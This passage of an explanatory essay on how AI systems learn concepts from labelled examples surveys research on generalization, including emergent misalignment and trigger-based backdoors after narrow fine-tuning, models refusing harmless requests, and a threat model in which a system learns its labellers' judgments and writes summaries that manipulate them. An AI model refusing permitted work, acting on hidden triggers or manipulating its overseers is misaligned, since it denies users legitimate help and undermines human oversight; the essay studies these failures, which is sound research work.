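The original labels fitted 17 conjunctions, including rule B, which relied on paperwork. The new labels rule out rule B, because neither patient's agreement was recorded, and leave only one rule. This is an improvement in that the learner no longer has to choose, but the rule captures the labellers' concept rather than the designer's. At the second hospital, it would recognise the consent of the woman whose spoken agreement nobody wrote down, but it would also accept the agreement of the man who signed a form he could not follow.

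### Agreement on clear cases

Disagreement about difficult cases can make labellers seem further apart than they are. The DICES conversations came from people who were trying to make a chatbot misbehave, so they probably produced more disagreement than ordinary conversations would. Almost all of Sommers's participants agreed that a patient who refuses an operation has not consented to it, and most thought that blackmail undermines consent. A designer might reasonably reply that people share the core of each concept and disagree only about difficult cases.

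This agreement gives the designer good reason to reject any system that treats a flat refusal as consent, whatever the labellers think about lies. It also makes it unlikely that the labellers are using the word "consent" in completely unrelated ways, which would make teaching by examples hopeless.

Agreement between labellers does not show that they have the same concept. A legal theorist and one of Sommers's typical participants would give the same verdicts on refusal, threats and incapacity, and would discover their difference only when asked about a lie. If the hospital labelled only refusals and threats, its labellers could agree perfectly and the designer would never learn that their concepts differed.

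If the hospital keeps only the cases on which everyone agrees, it drops cases 4 and 8 and loses all the evidence about whether a patient needs to know the material facts. No other cases in the table distinguish the lay rule from rule A, so the remaining ten labels fit 18 conjunctions: the original 17 and the lay rule.

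## Which rule do trained models learn when the examples fit several?

A set of labels can fit many rules, but researchers can test which one a trained system follows. They train it on examples that fit two rules and then test it on cases where the rules disagree. A well-known demonstration used CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the end.

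### Features that people do not notice

A person watching CoinRun can see both rules, but image classifiers can follow rules that no person would think of. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a photograph of a panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon, with 99.3 per cent confidence, after researchers added a pattern of pixels too faint for people to see. Researchers call such images adversarial examples.

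Many researchers first assumed that the classifiers had memorised noise in their training images. Buckner cites two findings by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that count against this. Networks trained only on adversarial images classified new, ordinary images well. When the team stripped the training images of features that people cannot perceive, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. Noise specific to one training set would not have helped with new images, so the networks must have found patterns that carry real information about what an image shows.

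Buckner connects this with Goodman's riddle. Quine had argued that natural selection shaped the human sense of similarity to fit the world. Buckner replies that this gives people a reason to rely on the features they notice, but does not show that other features are unprojectible. The hidden features in these images support predictions about new images. In that respect they are more like rule B, which relied on hospital records, than like grue.

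Buckner leaves open whether the hidden features belong to the objects in the pictures or are artefacts, by-products of the way a system processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, helps to predict where the light came from but is not part of the scene. Some birds, however, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see striking contrasts in plumage that looks drab to people. Those contrasts are real, so a feature that people cannot perceive is not necessarily an artefact.

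He suggests checking whether the same feature appears in networks with different designs, and whether changing the feature changes anything else. The second check would expose rule B because, although forms predicted consent perfectly at the first hospital, adding a form to a file does not make the patient better informed. A system that has only the twelve labelled cases cannot run this check, because somebody has to alter the records and then talk to the patients.

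### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) measured which rule a language model picks up from labelled examples in its prompt. Each prompt held 16 examples, eight marked 1 and eight marked 0. In one prompt, every text marked 1 was a positive film review and every text marked 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the labels could stand for sentiment or for subject. The team then asked the model to label texts on which the two rules disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews. Each experiment used three sets of examples and 1,200 test texts.

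They tested the original GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The table shows how often each model followed the standard label for the task instead of a rival feature such as length, subject or capital letters. A model that followed both equally often would score 50 per cent.

| Task | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-trained GPT-3 |
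|---|---|---|
| Is the review positive? | 89% | 97% |
| Does the second sentence follow from the first? | 32% | 66% |
| Is the answer to the question yes or no? | 38% | 73% |
| Is the comment toxic? | 46% | 46% |

Both models strongly favoured sentiment. On the second and third tasks, the original model mostly followed the rival features, while the instruction-trained model mostly followed the standard labels. After seeing this result, Si and colleagues suggested that the further training may have included similar tasks.

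Toxicity is the closest of the four to harm, and neither model clearly preferred it to the alternatives. The labels may be partly responsible, because people disagree about which comments are toxic. A model that consistently applied its own notion of toxicity would therefore differ from the dataset's labels on some test cases.

The team also tried to steer the models, and found it easier to steer the instruction-trained model away from toxicity than towards it. In one experiment they replaced half of the demonstrations with texts that fit only the rule they wanted. The model's use of toxicity rose from 46 to just under 58 per cent when they favoured toxicity, and its use of the rival features rose from 54 to 68 per cent when they favoured those. Written instructions worked better, reaching 60 per cent for toxicity and 77 per cent for the rival features.

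Si and colleagues tried to teach the instruction-trained model to sort reviews by their final punctuation mark, using 16 demonstrations, half of which contradicted the sentiment rule. The model still followed sentiment on 98 per cent of the test cases, whereas the learners in the earlier calculations reject a rule as soon as one label conflicts with it. When the demonstrations favoured the subject of the review instead, the model's use of the subject rule rose from 8 to 99 per cent. The team thinks that a model may partly recognise a familiar task in the prompt instead of working out how the texts relate to the labels. If so, examples would be a good way to point to a concept the model already has but a poor way to teach it a new one.

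Later work on models other than GPT-3 has also found that ambiguous examples cause trouble. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) describes a way to construct such examples by pairing English words with Japanese translations that are also correct Chinese. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares two pools of ten labelled pairs. The pairs in one pool fit several rules, and those in the other point more firmly to a single rule. The researchers put two, four or eight pairs in each prompt and tested two models on new cases. Accuracy was higher with the second pool, and the gap generally grew as they added pairs, so extra examples helped less when they still fit the same several rules.

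A model may also learn more than one rule without its answers showing this. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested models on prompts that each contained one corrupted demonstration, which pointed to the wrong arithmetic operation. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity found both the correct and the misleading operation in the intermediate layers. The twelve consent cases do not conflict as these demonstrations did, but the result shows that it may be too simple to ask which single rule a model has learned.

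### Narrow examples that change a model broadly

Developers often fine-tune a language model by training it further on a small set of examples. These usually cover a narrow task and leave open how the model should behave elsewhere. Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write code with security flaws also behaved badly in areas unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment (reported in Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*). The examples fit the rule "write insecure code" and the much broader rule "act against people's interests" equally well. When the training examples contained insecure code only after a certain trigger, the models misbehaved only when the trigger was present.

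The same thing can happen with harmless examples. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for the name of a bird species and the answer is a 19th-century name no longer in use. After three passes through the examples, the model answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. It gave the number of American states as 38 and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

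A designer who wanted old bird names would probably have expected the model to learn only those, but the examples also fit a 19th-century character who appears whenever the subject is birds, and one who is always there. Betley and colleagues explain the outcome in terms of probability. Let D be the training examples, G the general 19th-century character and N the narrow one that appears only for birds. Bayes' theorem gives

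P(G | D) / P(N | D) = [P(D | G) / P(D | N)] × [P(G) / P(N)].

An ordinary modern assistant would almost never give 208 old-fashioned names in a row, so the examples are strong evidence against the character that GPT-4.1 started with. But G and N make the examples equally probable, so the first fraction on the right is 1, and only the second, the ratio of the prior probabilities, can make one character more probable than the other. Simplicity affected the choice between rules A and B in the same way, since the labels left that ratio unchanged too.

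Betley and colleagues suggest two reasons why the general character might have the higher prior. First, GPT-4.1 was trained on many texts by 19th-century writers and presumably none by anyone who writes like them only when asked about birds. Second, the narrow character may be more complex for the network to represent. They cite Turner and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models on malicious medical advice and found that, for the same performance on the training examples, narrow misalignment was more complex than broad misalignment, as measured by the overall size of the parameters. Betley and colleagues had not yet tried this measurement on the bird names.

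They call their account a post hoc explanation and say they have no general theory of when narrow training will have broad effects. They cite methods for predicting emergent misalignment from a dataset without fine-tuning on it, but these apply only to that special case.

The explanation gets some support from a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers rewrite the training prompts to ask openly for the unwanted behaviour. Hunter and colleagues report that this reduces emergent misalignment, possibly because the behaviour is less surprising when the prompt requests it. In terms of the formula, writing insecure code on request is little evidence of a malicious character. But Betley and colleagues point out that developers have to know which generalisation they want to prevent, and few would think to guard against a model acting as if it were in the 19th century.

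These fine-tuned models may not have adopted any one rule consistently. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions several times, choosing questions where neither ambiguity nor indifference could justify a change of answer. Narrowly fine-tuned models typically contradicted themselves often, including on AI safety, while the leading commercial models in the study rarely did. The bird-name model may likewise have a loose set of 19th-century habits and no settled view of the date. Betley and colleagues allow for this, saying that its new persona need not be a single coherent character. The contradictions also make it risky to generalize from experiments on narrow fine-tuning to the models that companies release.

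### Quus or bad arithmetic?

Addition has an advantage over consent as a test case because everyone agrees on the right answer for every new sum. Barman and colleagues fine-tuned small language models on 50,000 sums each, then tested them on longer numbers. The table shows how often each model got the whole answer right. The model in the Abacus row also received information about which digits belong in the same column.

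| Model | Longest numbers in training | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 95% | 16% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with Abacus | 20 digits | 92% | 73% | 34% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 99% | 14% | 2% |

Accuracy on addition fell just past the training limit, wherever that limit was. This looks like quus, which matches addition up to a threshold and then does something else. Lucie-7B could add numbers of up to 30 digits almost perfectly, while Llama-3.2-1B almost always failed with 16 or 17 digits. Lucie-7B is larger, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the length of the numbers was not the only problem.

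The models may have learned addition but been unable to carry it out on longer numbers, just as a child who understands addition can still misread a column in a 30-digit sum. The Abacus result supports this explanation somewhat, because the column information contains nothing about carrying but still raised accuracy on the longest numbers from 0 to 34 per cent. But the Abacus model was trained separately, so the column information may have changed the rule it learned instead of helping it apply the same one. Barman and colleagues favour this second interpretation and describe the column information as an inductive bias that limits how the examples can be extended.

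In another experiment, Barman and colleagues tried to read the last digit of the sum from Llama-3.2-1B's internal state. After ordinary fine-tuning, they could do so only 13 per cent of the time. Extra training on the structure of numbers raised this to 85 per cent, but accuracy still collapsed on longer sums. They concede that their test does not fully separate the model's ability to represent a long number from its ability to apply the addition rule to it.

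They also gave several models an explicit rule for adding one column at a time and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent of sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 per cent with 35-digit numbers. Occasional slips could account for most of this decline. If each step had the same independent chance of going wrong, 90 per cent accuracy over five steps would imply about 48 per cent over 35. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 per cent to zero, whereas the same calculation predicts 25 per cent, so slips at a steady rate cannot be the whole explanation for its decline. Even with five-digit numbers, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums came with correct steps, so it apparently got most of the others without following the rule as written.

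These scores do not show whether the models had learned a quus-like rule, because they record only whether an answer was right. The wrong answers would be better evidence. A model with a definite rule for long numbers should make the same kind of mistake each time, as someone who follows quus always answers 5, while slips should produce scattered errors. This evidence would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who can always describe a consistent mistake as a different rule, but it would help a developer decide what to do. A calculator or more practice would help a system that slips, but a system that consistently follows rule B would still overlook unrecorded consent after more practice.

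### Refusals of harmless requests

Developers teach language models to refuse harmful requests partly by showing them examples of refusals. If the requests in those examples often contain alarming words, a model can learn to refuse requests because of those words. XSTest and later test sets check for this with harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) observe that training data shows that a behaviour should occur but "rarely specifies the full boundary of when".

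They built a program that searches for such failures automatically. It combines features of ordinary prompts, uses a language model to write a prompt with those features, and scores the reply of the model under test. It then repeats the process, favouring the features that led to the worst replies. One search produced a prompt in which a user wanted a programming function called "purchaseVoucher", modelled on an existing one called "getInvoiceList". The reply from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 described the request as "extremely dangerous and likely illegal". OpenAI's GPT-5.1 refused a legitimate educational question about the Holocaust.

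For these two models and two others, all 75 prompts that the search finally selected produced an unwarranted refusal. For Anthropic's Opus 4.5, only 1 per cent did. These figures do not measure how often people meet such refusals in everyday use, because the program searched for them. But the failures were repeatable. When Murray and colleagues reworded the prompts that had triggered refusals and other misplaced behaviour, and sampled many replies to each version, the failures usually recurred in tens of per cent of replies.

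Companies do not publish the training data of these models, so Murray and colleagues could not trace the refusals to particular examples. They could do this for Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all of its training data. About 250 of its training examples correct a false assumption about an invention. In one, a user asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the assistant replies that he did not. After training, the model wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

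The intended rule was to reject false claims about inventors, but rejecting every question of the form "When did X invent Y?" fitted the 250 examples just as well. Murray and colleagues then trained new models with different numbers of these examples and with added questions about true inventions. Removing the original examples or adding the true ones made the models reject fewer true claims, and they still rejected more than 90 per cent of the false ones. Because changing the suspected cause changed the behaviour, this is stronger evidence than an explanation alone. But the researchers knew which examples to add only because they had already found the failure.

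A model may refuse a harmless request even if its concept of harm is correct. When Murray and colleagues asked Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. It contradicted the user despite having the right sum. Other researchers have reported that language models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model could similarly represent the voucher request as harmless and still refuse it because of the request's financial vocabulary. A developer who saw only the refusal might then collect more labels for harm, when the fault lay in the link between the model's judgement and its behaviour.

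### Could anyone have predicted it?

Most of the explanations so far were proposed after the results were known. Hunter and colleagues tested how well anyone can predict what a model will learn. They chose 24 traits, including cooperation, honesty, power-seeking and willingness to comply with harmful requests. For each trait, they fine-tuned three models on 50 examples that displayed it, then measured how the other traits had changed. They also tried to produce each trait in other ways, such as by putting an instruction in the prompt.

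They scored each forecast by its rank correlation with the changes that fine-tuning actually caused. A score of 1 means the forecast put the changes in exactly the right order, and 0 means it ordered them no better than chance.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| An instruction in the prompt to display the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning the model on other traits | 0.58 |
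| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | 0.35 |
| The effect of fine-tuning on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' own predictions | 0.24 |

Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, to forecast the results from the definitions and test questions for all the traits, without seeing the results themselves. They also gave it various theories of generalisation, including one that training settles on the simplest feature that fits the examples. None clearly led to better forecasts than asking it to rely on its own judgement. A preference for simplicity may still explain a good deal about neural networks, but it did not help Claude work out which features would count as simple.

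Human psychology was sometimes a badly misleading guide to how the models would generalize. Fine-tuning them on examples of cooperation made them less agreeable and less caring towards users, even though cooperative people tend to be agreeable and considerate. It also made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests. A developer could easily have approved every cooperation example without suspecting this.

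The result also depended on the training method. Hunter and colleagues trained the same models by reinforcement learning, rewarding replies that displayed the chosen trait. The side effects had a correlation of only 0.42 with those of fine-tuning on examples. Two developers who wanted the same trait but used different methods could therefore end up with models that differ in other ways.

The study used only one training run for each combination of trait, method and model. Another AI model scored the replies, though a second one largely agreed with its scores. Some of the traits are also closely related, so part of what the study counts as a side effect may be the intended change itself. Hunter and colleagues do not know how well an ideal forecaster could have done.

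The best forecasts came from training other models the same way and checking the results. The hospital's designer could likewise train several models on the twelve cases and test each on the case of the woman whose consent nobody wrote down. If they all classified her as not having consented, the designer could predict with some confidence that the next model would follow rule B. But the designer would recognise this as a mistake only because she already knew that the woman had consented.

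## Do AI systems share the assumptions that let people learn from examples?

Developers may have to train several models to find out what a set of examples teaches, but a mother who points at a spoon and names it can usually guess what her child will call a spoon next, even though a single example fits even more rules than the designer's twelve cases do. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) observe in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from only a handful of examples, and infer that a child must do nearly all the work of identifying possible meanings before hearing the word. Twelve labelled cases may be plenty for an AI system that has already formed the same categories as people, but they may teach a system with different categories a concept that no person would have considered.

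### Why pointing works between people

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) retells a thought experiment of Quine's. A linguist studying an unknown language sees a speaker point towards a rabbit in the grass and say "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "rabbit stage", a brief slice of a rabbit's life. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, so pointing at more rabbits will not help the linguist choose between these meanings. Choosing between "green" and "grue" is easier because they classify some emeralds differently, and someone who waits until after t can check those emeralds.

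Consent is similarly ambiguous. In each positive case in the designer's table, the patient performs an act of agreeing and is also in a state of agreement, which may last for hours. "Consent" could mean either. If a patient says yes in the morning and panics on the operating table in the afternoon, she has still performed the act but is no longer in the state. Each of the twelve cases describes a single moment, so the labels cannot show which the designer means.

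People rarely get stuck on such alternatives. To both the speaker and the linguist, the whole animal stands out more than its ears do. Part of this agreement may come from the innate sense of similarity that Quine described. Rane and colleagues emphasise shared experience. Two people who talk about apples have both seen, held and tasted them, and have learned the word in similar surroundings. They also notice and correct misunderstandings as they talk.

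A learner can also draw conclusions from the teacher's choice of examples. Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* describes an experiment in which people saw photographs of either one or three toy animals labelled with an invented word, such as "blicket". They then picked out the other blickets from 24 objects. After one example, their choices spread out gradually to similar objects. After three dalmatians, they mostly picked dalmatians. It would have been an odd coincidence for a teacher who meant dogs in general to show three dalmatians.

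### The size principle

Tenenbaum's explanation of this behaviour relies on what he calls the size principle. Suppose that a teacher draws n examples at random from the things a rule covers. If |rule| is the number of those things, the probability of getting these particular examples is

P(examples | rule) = 1 / |rule|^n

provided the rule covers all of them, and zero otherwise. A rule that covers few things therefore gains on a broader one with every example that fits both.

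He tested this with a number game. Eight people saw one or more numbers that a computer program accepted, and rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 others. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 slightly higher than 9, and 17 slightly higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two as likely and almost everything else as unlikely. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and six powers of two from 2 to 64, so the four examples favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1.

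The size principle cannot do this alone. Tenenbaum mentions the rule "all powers of two, except 32 or 4", which covers exactly the four numbers people saw. The principle favours this grue-like rule over "powers of two" by (6/4)⁴, about 5 to 1. His model avoids the rule because he leaves it out of the hypothesis space. He includes intervals and a short list of familiar mathematical properties, which he chose by looking at which numbers people consider similar. The model's success at predicting people's answers therefore depends on a hypothesis space that already resembles people's own.

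### Three patients who consented

Suppose the hospital's system uses the size principle, and the designer shows it three examples of consent. Rule A, with its four conditions, covers 4 of the 64 possible cases. Rule B requires only a record and covers 32. If the system assumes the examples are drawn at random from the concept, they favour rule A over rule B by (32/4)³ = 512 to 1.

This helps the designer less than it seems to, because the examples favour a still narrower rule over rule A. All three patients came from the first hospital, so all three agreements were on record, and the rule "A and recorded" fits them too. That rule covers 2 cases and rule A covers 4, so the examples favour the narrower rule by (4/2)³ = 8 to 1.

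The outcome also depends on the prior. Before the system sees any examples, the four-bit code described earlier makes rule B 4,096 times as probable as rule A, and rule A 16 times as probable as "A and recorded". The table combines these figures with the size principle.

| Random examples of consent, all recorded | Rule B or rule A | Rule A or "A and recorded" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B by 4,096 to 1 | A by 16 to 1 |
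| 3 | B by 8 to 1 | A by 2 to 1 |
| 4 | even | even |
| 5 | A by 8 to 1 | "A and recorded" by 2 to 1 |

With this prior, rule A does not beat both rivals at any number of examples. As the number grows, it goes from losing to a rule that is too broad to losing to one that is too narrow.

The system's assumption about the examples is also false. If they were random draws from the 4 cases that rule A covers, about half would lack a record, and a single unrecorded example would eliminate both rivals. Every example has a record because the first hospital records every valid agreement. Only 32 of the 64 cases can occur there, and all three rules count the same two of them as consent. If the system accounted for this, the examples would be equally probable under all three rules, and the 512 to 1 ratio would disappear. The size principle helps when the learner knows how the teacher found the examples,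 but it can mislead a learner that assumes the wrong method.

People do not apply the size principle uniformly either. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) tested it on varied datasets and found support for its broad applicability. *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) found that people followed it more often when told explicitly that the examples came from the concept, but still not consistently.

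A teacher who wants to be understood picks the most informative examples instead of drawing them at random. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether a robot should assume that people teach this way or that they simply act as they think best, without trying to teach. They model learning as a game in which the robot and the person receive the same payoff. They prove that the second, literal assumption is more robust, because a robot that wrongly assumes people are literal loses less than one that wrongly assumes they are teaching. Their experiments with human data supported this result.

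The designer's table shows how the other assumption can go wrong. Case 2 differs from case 1 only in that the patient could not withdraw. A system that assumes careful teaching would infer that the designer included case 2 to show that withdrawal does not matter. Because no case shows the same for records, the system would also infer that records do matter, when in fact the designer had no unrecorded agreement to include.

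### The same game with language models

In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave the number game to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and compared its answers with existing human data. They used 255 sets of examples, asked about every number from 1 to 100, and averaged ten runs.

When people saw a single number, such as 15, they accepted some nearby numbers and some multiples of 5. Given a single number, o1-mini mostly accepted only that number. Its answers became more like people's with more examples, and with four examples a Bayesian model like Tenenbaum's described both about equally well. Even then, o1-mini relied more on mathematical rules and made little use of how close a number was to the examples.

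Bazigaran and Sohn then removed parts of the Bayesian model to see which parts mattered. They measured how far each version was from the actual answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Distance from people | Distance from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Without the prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The version without a prior fitted people worst but o1-mini best. Without a prior, a learner adopts the smallest rule that covers the examples, which for a single number is the number itself. Such a learner would never reach rule A from the hospital's examples, because "A and recorded" is smaller and fits them equally well. Removing the size principle made almost no difference to the fit with people, which agrees with Fernbach's doubts about how consistently people use it.

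Three other models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B) gave less systematic answers than o1-mini. All four models date from 2024 and were prompted to answer directly with yes or no, so the experiment is weak evidence of what current models would do with time to reason. But it does show that a model can be good at mathematics and still extend a mathematical concept differently from people.

### Learning what people select

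A learner that reasons about how people chose its examples may take that reasoning further than the designer would like. AI safety researchers have worried that the true explanation of any set of labelled examples is that people picked and labelled them. A very capable system may find this explanation and learn the rule "whatever the labelling team would mark as consent" instead of rule A. One researcher compares this to looking at a pointing finger and ignoring what it points to.

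Labelling mistakes give the system a reason to prefer this rule. Suppose 1 per cent of the labels depart from rule A because the labellers were tired or misread a file. A learner that adopts rule A has to treat these as random errors, and needs about 81 bits to specify which of 1,000 labels are wrong, or about 8,100 bits for 100,000 labels. If the system can predict the mistakes from, say, the length of the file and the time of day, a model of the labellers becomes the simpler explanation once it takes fewer bits than specifying the errors. More labels of the same quality would therefore push a capable system towards modelling the labellers.

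The two rules agree on almost every ordinary case, and a designer might not mind which one the system had learned. They differ when something influences the labellers without affecting the patient's consent. If the system had learned the rule based on the labellers' judgments, and also wrote the case summaries they read, it could write summaries that persuade them to mark anything as consent, and those patients would count as having consented under its rule.

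The size principle and this worry both come from the ability to consider why a teacher chose particular examples. A system needs this ability to learn from a few examples as people do. A pupil who has it normally tries to work out what the teacher had in mind, not just what she will say next. One proposed remedy is for AI systems to reason about human intentions and categories in the same way. But a system that could do this well would already understand a good deal about how people think of consent.

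### Would a shared world produce shared concepts?

Some researchers expect AI systems to acquire human concepts anyway, because they learn about the same world. Wentworth and Lorell give conditions under which one mind's concept must be available to another. They model a concept as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that explains what they do observe. Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The theorem has three conditions:

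- Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: for each agent, once the value of the latent variable is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the value of Alice's latent variable.

A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. If Alice's is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whatever latent variable Bob uses, because X₁ and X₂ each contain all the information about Alice's variable, and Bob's must contain any information they share. The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, so Alice's is guaranteed to be a function of his only if she can calculate hers from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

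The main example is the temperature of a gas. Someone can measure it in any small region, and once they know it, knowing how the molecules move in one region barely helps predict how they move in a distant one. An alien physicist who predicted the gas equally well would need something equivalent to temperature. The theorem also allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy, which matters because exact natural latents are rare in practice.

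Wentworth and Lorell note that a natural latent does not always exist, and it is doubtful that consent is one. Suppose the two parts of the data are the conversation before an operation and the patient's behaviour afterwards. Neither part is enough to establish whether she consented. She may have hidden the pressure on her during the conversation, and a patient who agreed freely may still complain if the operation goes badly. Recorded agreement is a better candidate. If the hospital copies each record to the billing office and the pharmacy, anyone can learn from either copy whether the record exists, and once they know it does, they can learn little more about one copy from the other. Within the hospital's databases, the theorem therefore favours recorded agreement, the concept behind rule B.

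A system that observed more of the patient's life might find natural latents closer to rule A. If two separate interviews both reliably reveal whether a patient understood the procedure, her understanding is a natural latent. Prediction seems less likely to determine how much pressure is compatible with consent, since people who agree on every fact about a tailored disclosure can still disagree about that. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that Bob's model contains the information in Alice's concept. As Wentworth and Lorell say, Alice and Bob still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

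Language models can also learn human concepts from text that people wrote. To predict how a sentence about consent will continue, a model has to keep track of how people use the word. This is probably the best reason to expect a language model to have something like rule A available before it sees any labels. But the model also learns competing uses of a word, because its training text includes writing by groups that disagree, as lawyers, doctors and the public do about lies.

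### Evidence that representations converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI models are becoming more alike. A neural network represents each input as a long list of numbers, so researchers can measure how close together a model places any two inputs. The paper reports that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances they place between items become more similar, even though one kind works with images and the other with text. Huh and colleagues suggest that models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

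Part of this trend may come from the way researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons larger models get higher scores by chance. First, larger models represent each item with a longer list of numbers. Common measures of overall similarity give a positive score even to unrelated representations, and this score grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the length of the lists and n is the number of items compared. Second, larger models have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which tends to rise by chance as the number of comparisons grows.

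To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items, for instance pairing each picture with the wrong caption, to find out what scores chance would produce. They then counted only similarity above that level. The growth in overall similarity largely disappeared. Models still agreed about which items are close neighbours, but not about how close they are. (Chance affects agreement about neighbours much less. If each item has k neighbours among n items, unrelated models will on average agree on only a fraction k/(n − 1) of them, however large the models are.) Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other.

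*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures of neighbours and of overall similarity differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that correcting the best match over layers can cause the disappearance, and concludes that overall convergence remains an open question.

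Models may also resemble one another for reasons other than learning about the same world. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing, scored 0.864 on a standard similarity measure, while trained ones scored 0.612. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the networks' shared design. The trained models resembled one another mainly in how they processed their input, and they were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

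The neighbourhood result is the most relevant to the designer, but it offers limited reassurance. Two systems can both represent a spoken agreement as closer to a signed one than to a refusal, and still draw the boundary of consent in different places. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects that similarity doesn't show what a representation stands for. At the first hospital, an internal signal that responds to consent also responds to records. Two models could share that signal exactly, and there would still be no reason to call it "consent" rather than "recorded agreement". Most of this research also compares models with one another, so the concept they share could be one that people lack.

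### Concepts that people did not have

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched inside it for concepts that chess players did not already have. They call this set M − H, where M is the machine's concepts and H is people's.

Their method searched for directions in the network's internal activity that explain why AlphaZero prefers one sequence of moves to another. They kept only the concepts that another AI system could learn from and that contained information absent from the representations of human games. Then they picked chess positions to illustrate each concept. In one, most players would capture a pawn or piece on the side of the board where the fighting was, but AlphaZero retreated its queen to regroup on the other side.

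Four leading grandmasters tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of the same concepts, and then all did better on new positions. With only four players this is early evidence, but it suggests that a machine can have useful concepts that no person has formed, even when both play by the same rules and toward the same goal. That counts against the idea that a shared world is enough to produce the same concepts.

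The chess study also supports specifying concepts by examples, since the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's positions and moves alone, without definitions. They already had a large stock of chess concepts that overlapped with AlphaZero's, and Schut and colleagues chose them partly because they could generalise from a few positions. A beginner who saw the same queen retreat would have little idea what it was an example of. A system trained on human text may interpret the hospital's twelve cases more like a grandmaster, while one trained only on billing data would be closer to the beginner.

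### Aligning concepts before values

Rane and colleagues conclude that developers should make sure AI systems have human concepts before trying to give them human values. Their simplest example is a young child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult and the child may both want to divide the juice fairly and still quarrel, because the child lacks the concept of volume. Rane and colleagues also cite a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk. They attribute the death to the system having no concept of crossing outside a crosswalk, so better values would not have prevented it, just as they would not have prevented the quarrel.

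Rane and colleagues argue that a system's fluent use of a word is weak evidence that it has the concept. People can reasonably assume they mean the same thing by a word because they have similar bodies and experiences. Machines lack this similarity, so Rane and colleagues want stronger evidence from them. Training on human preferences does not provide that evidence, since it rewards behaviour and nobody knows exactly how it changes the underlying concepts. They recommend linking words to images, sounds and touch, testing systems against what a reasonable person would understand, and letting systems adjust their concepts through conversation.

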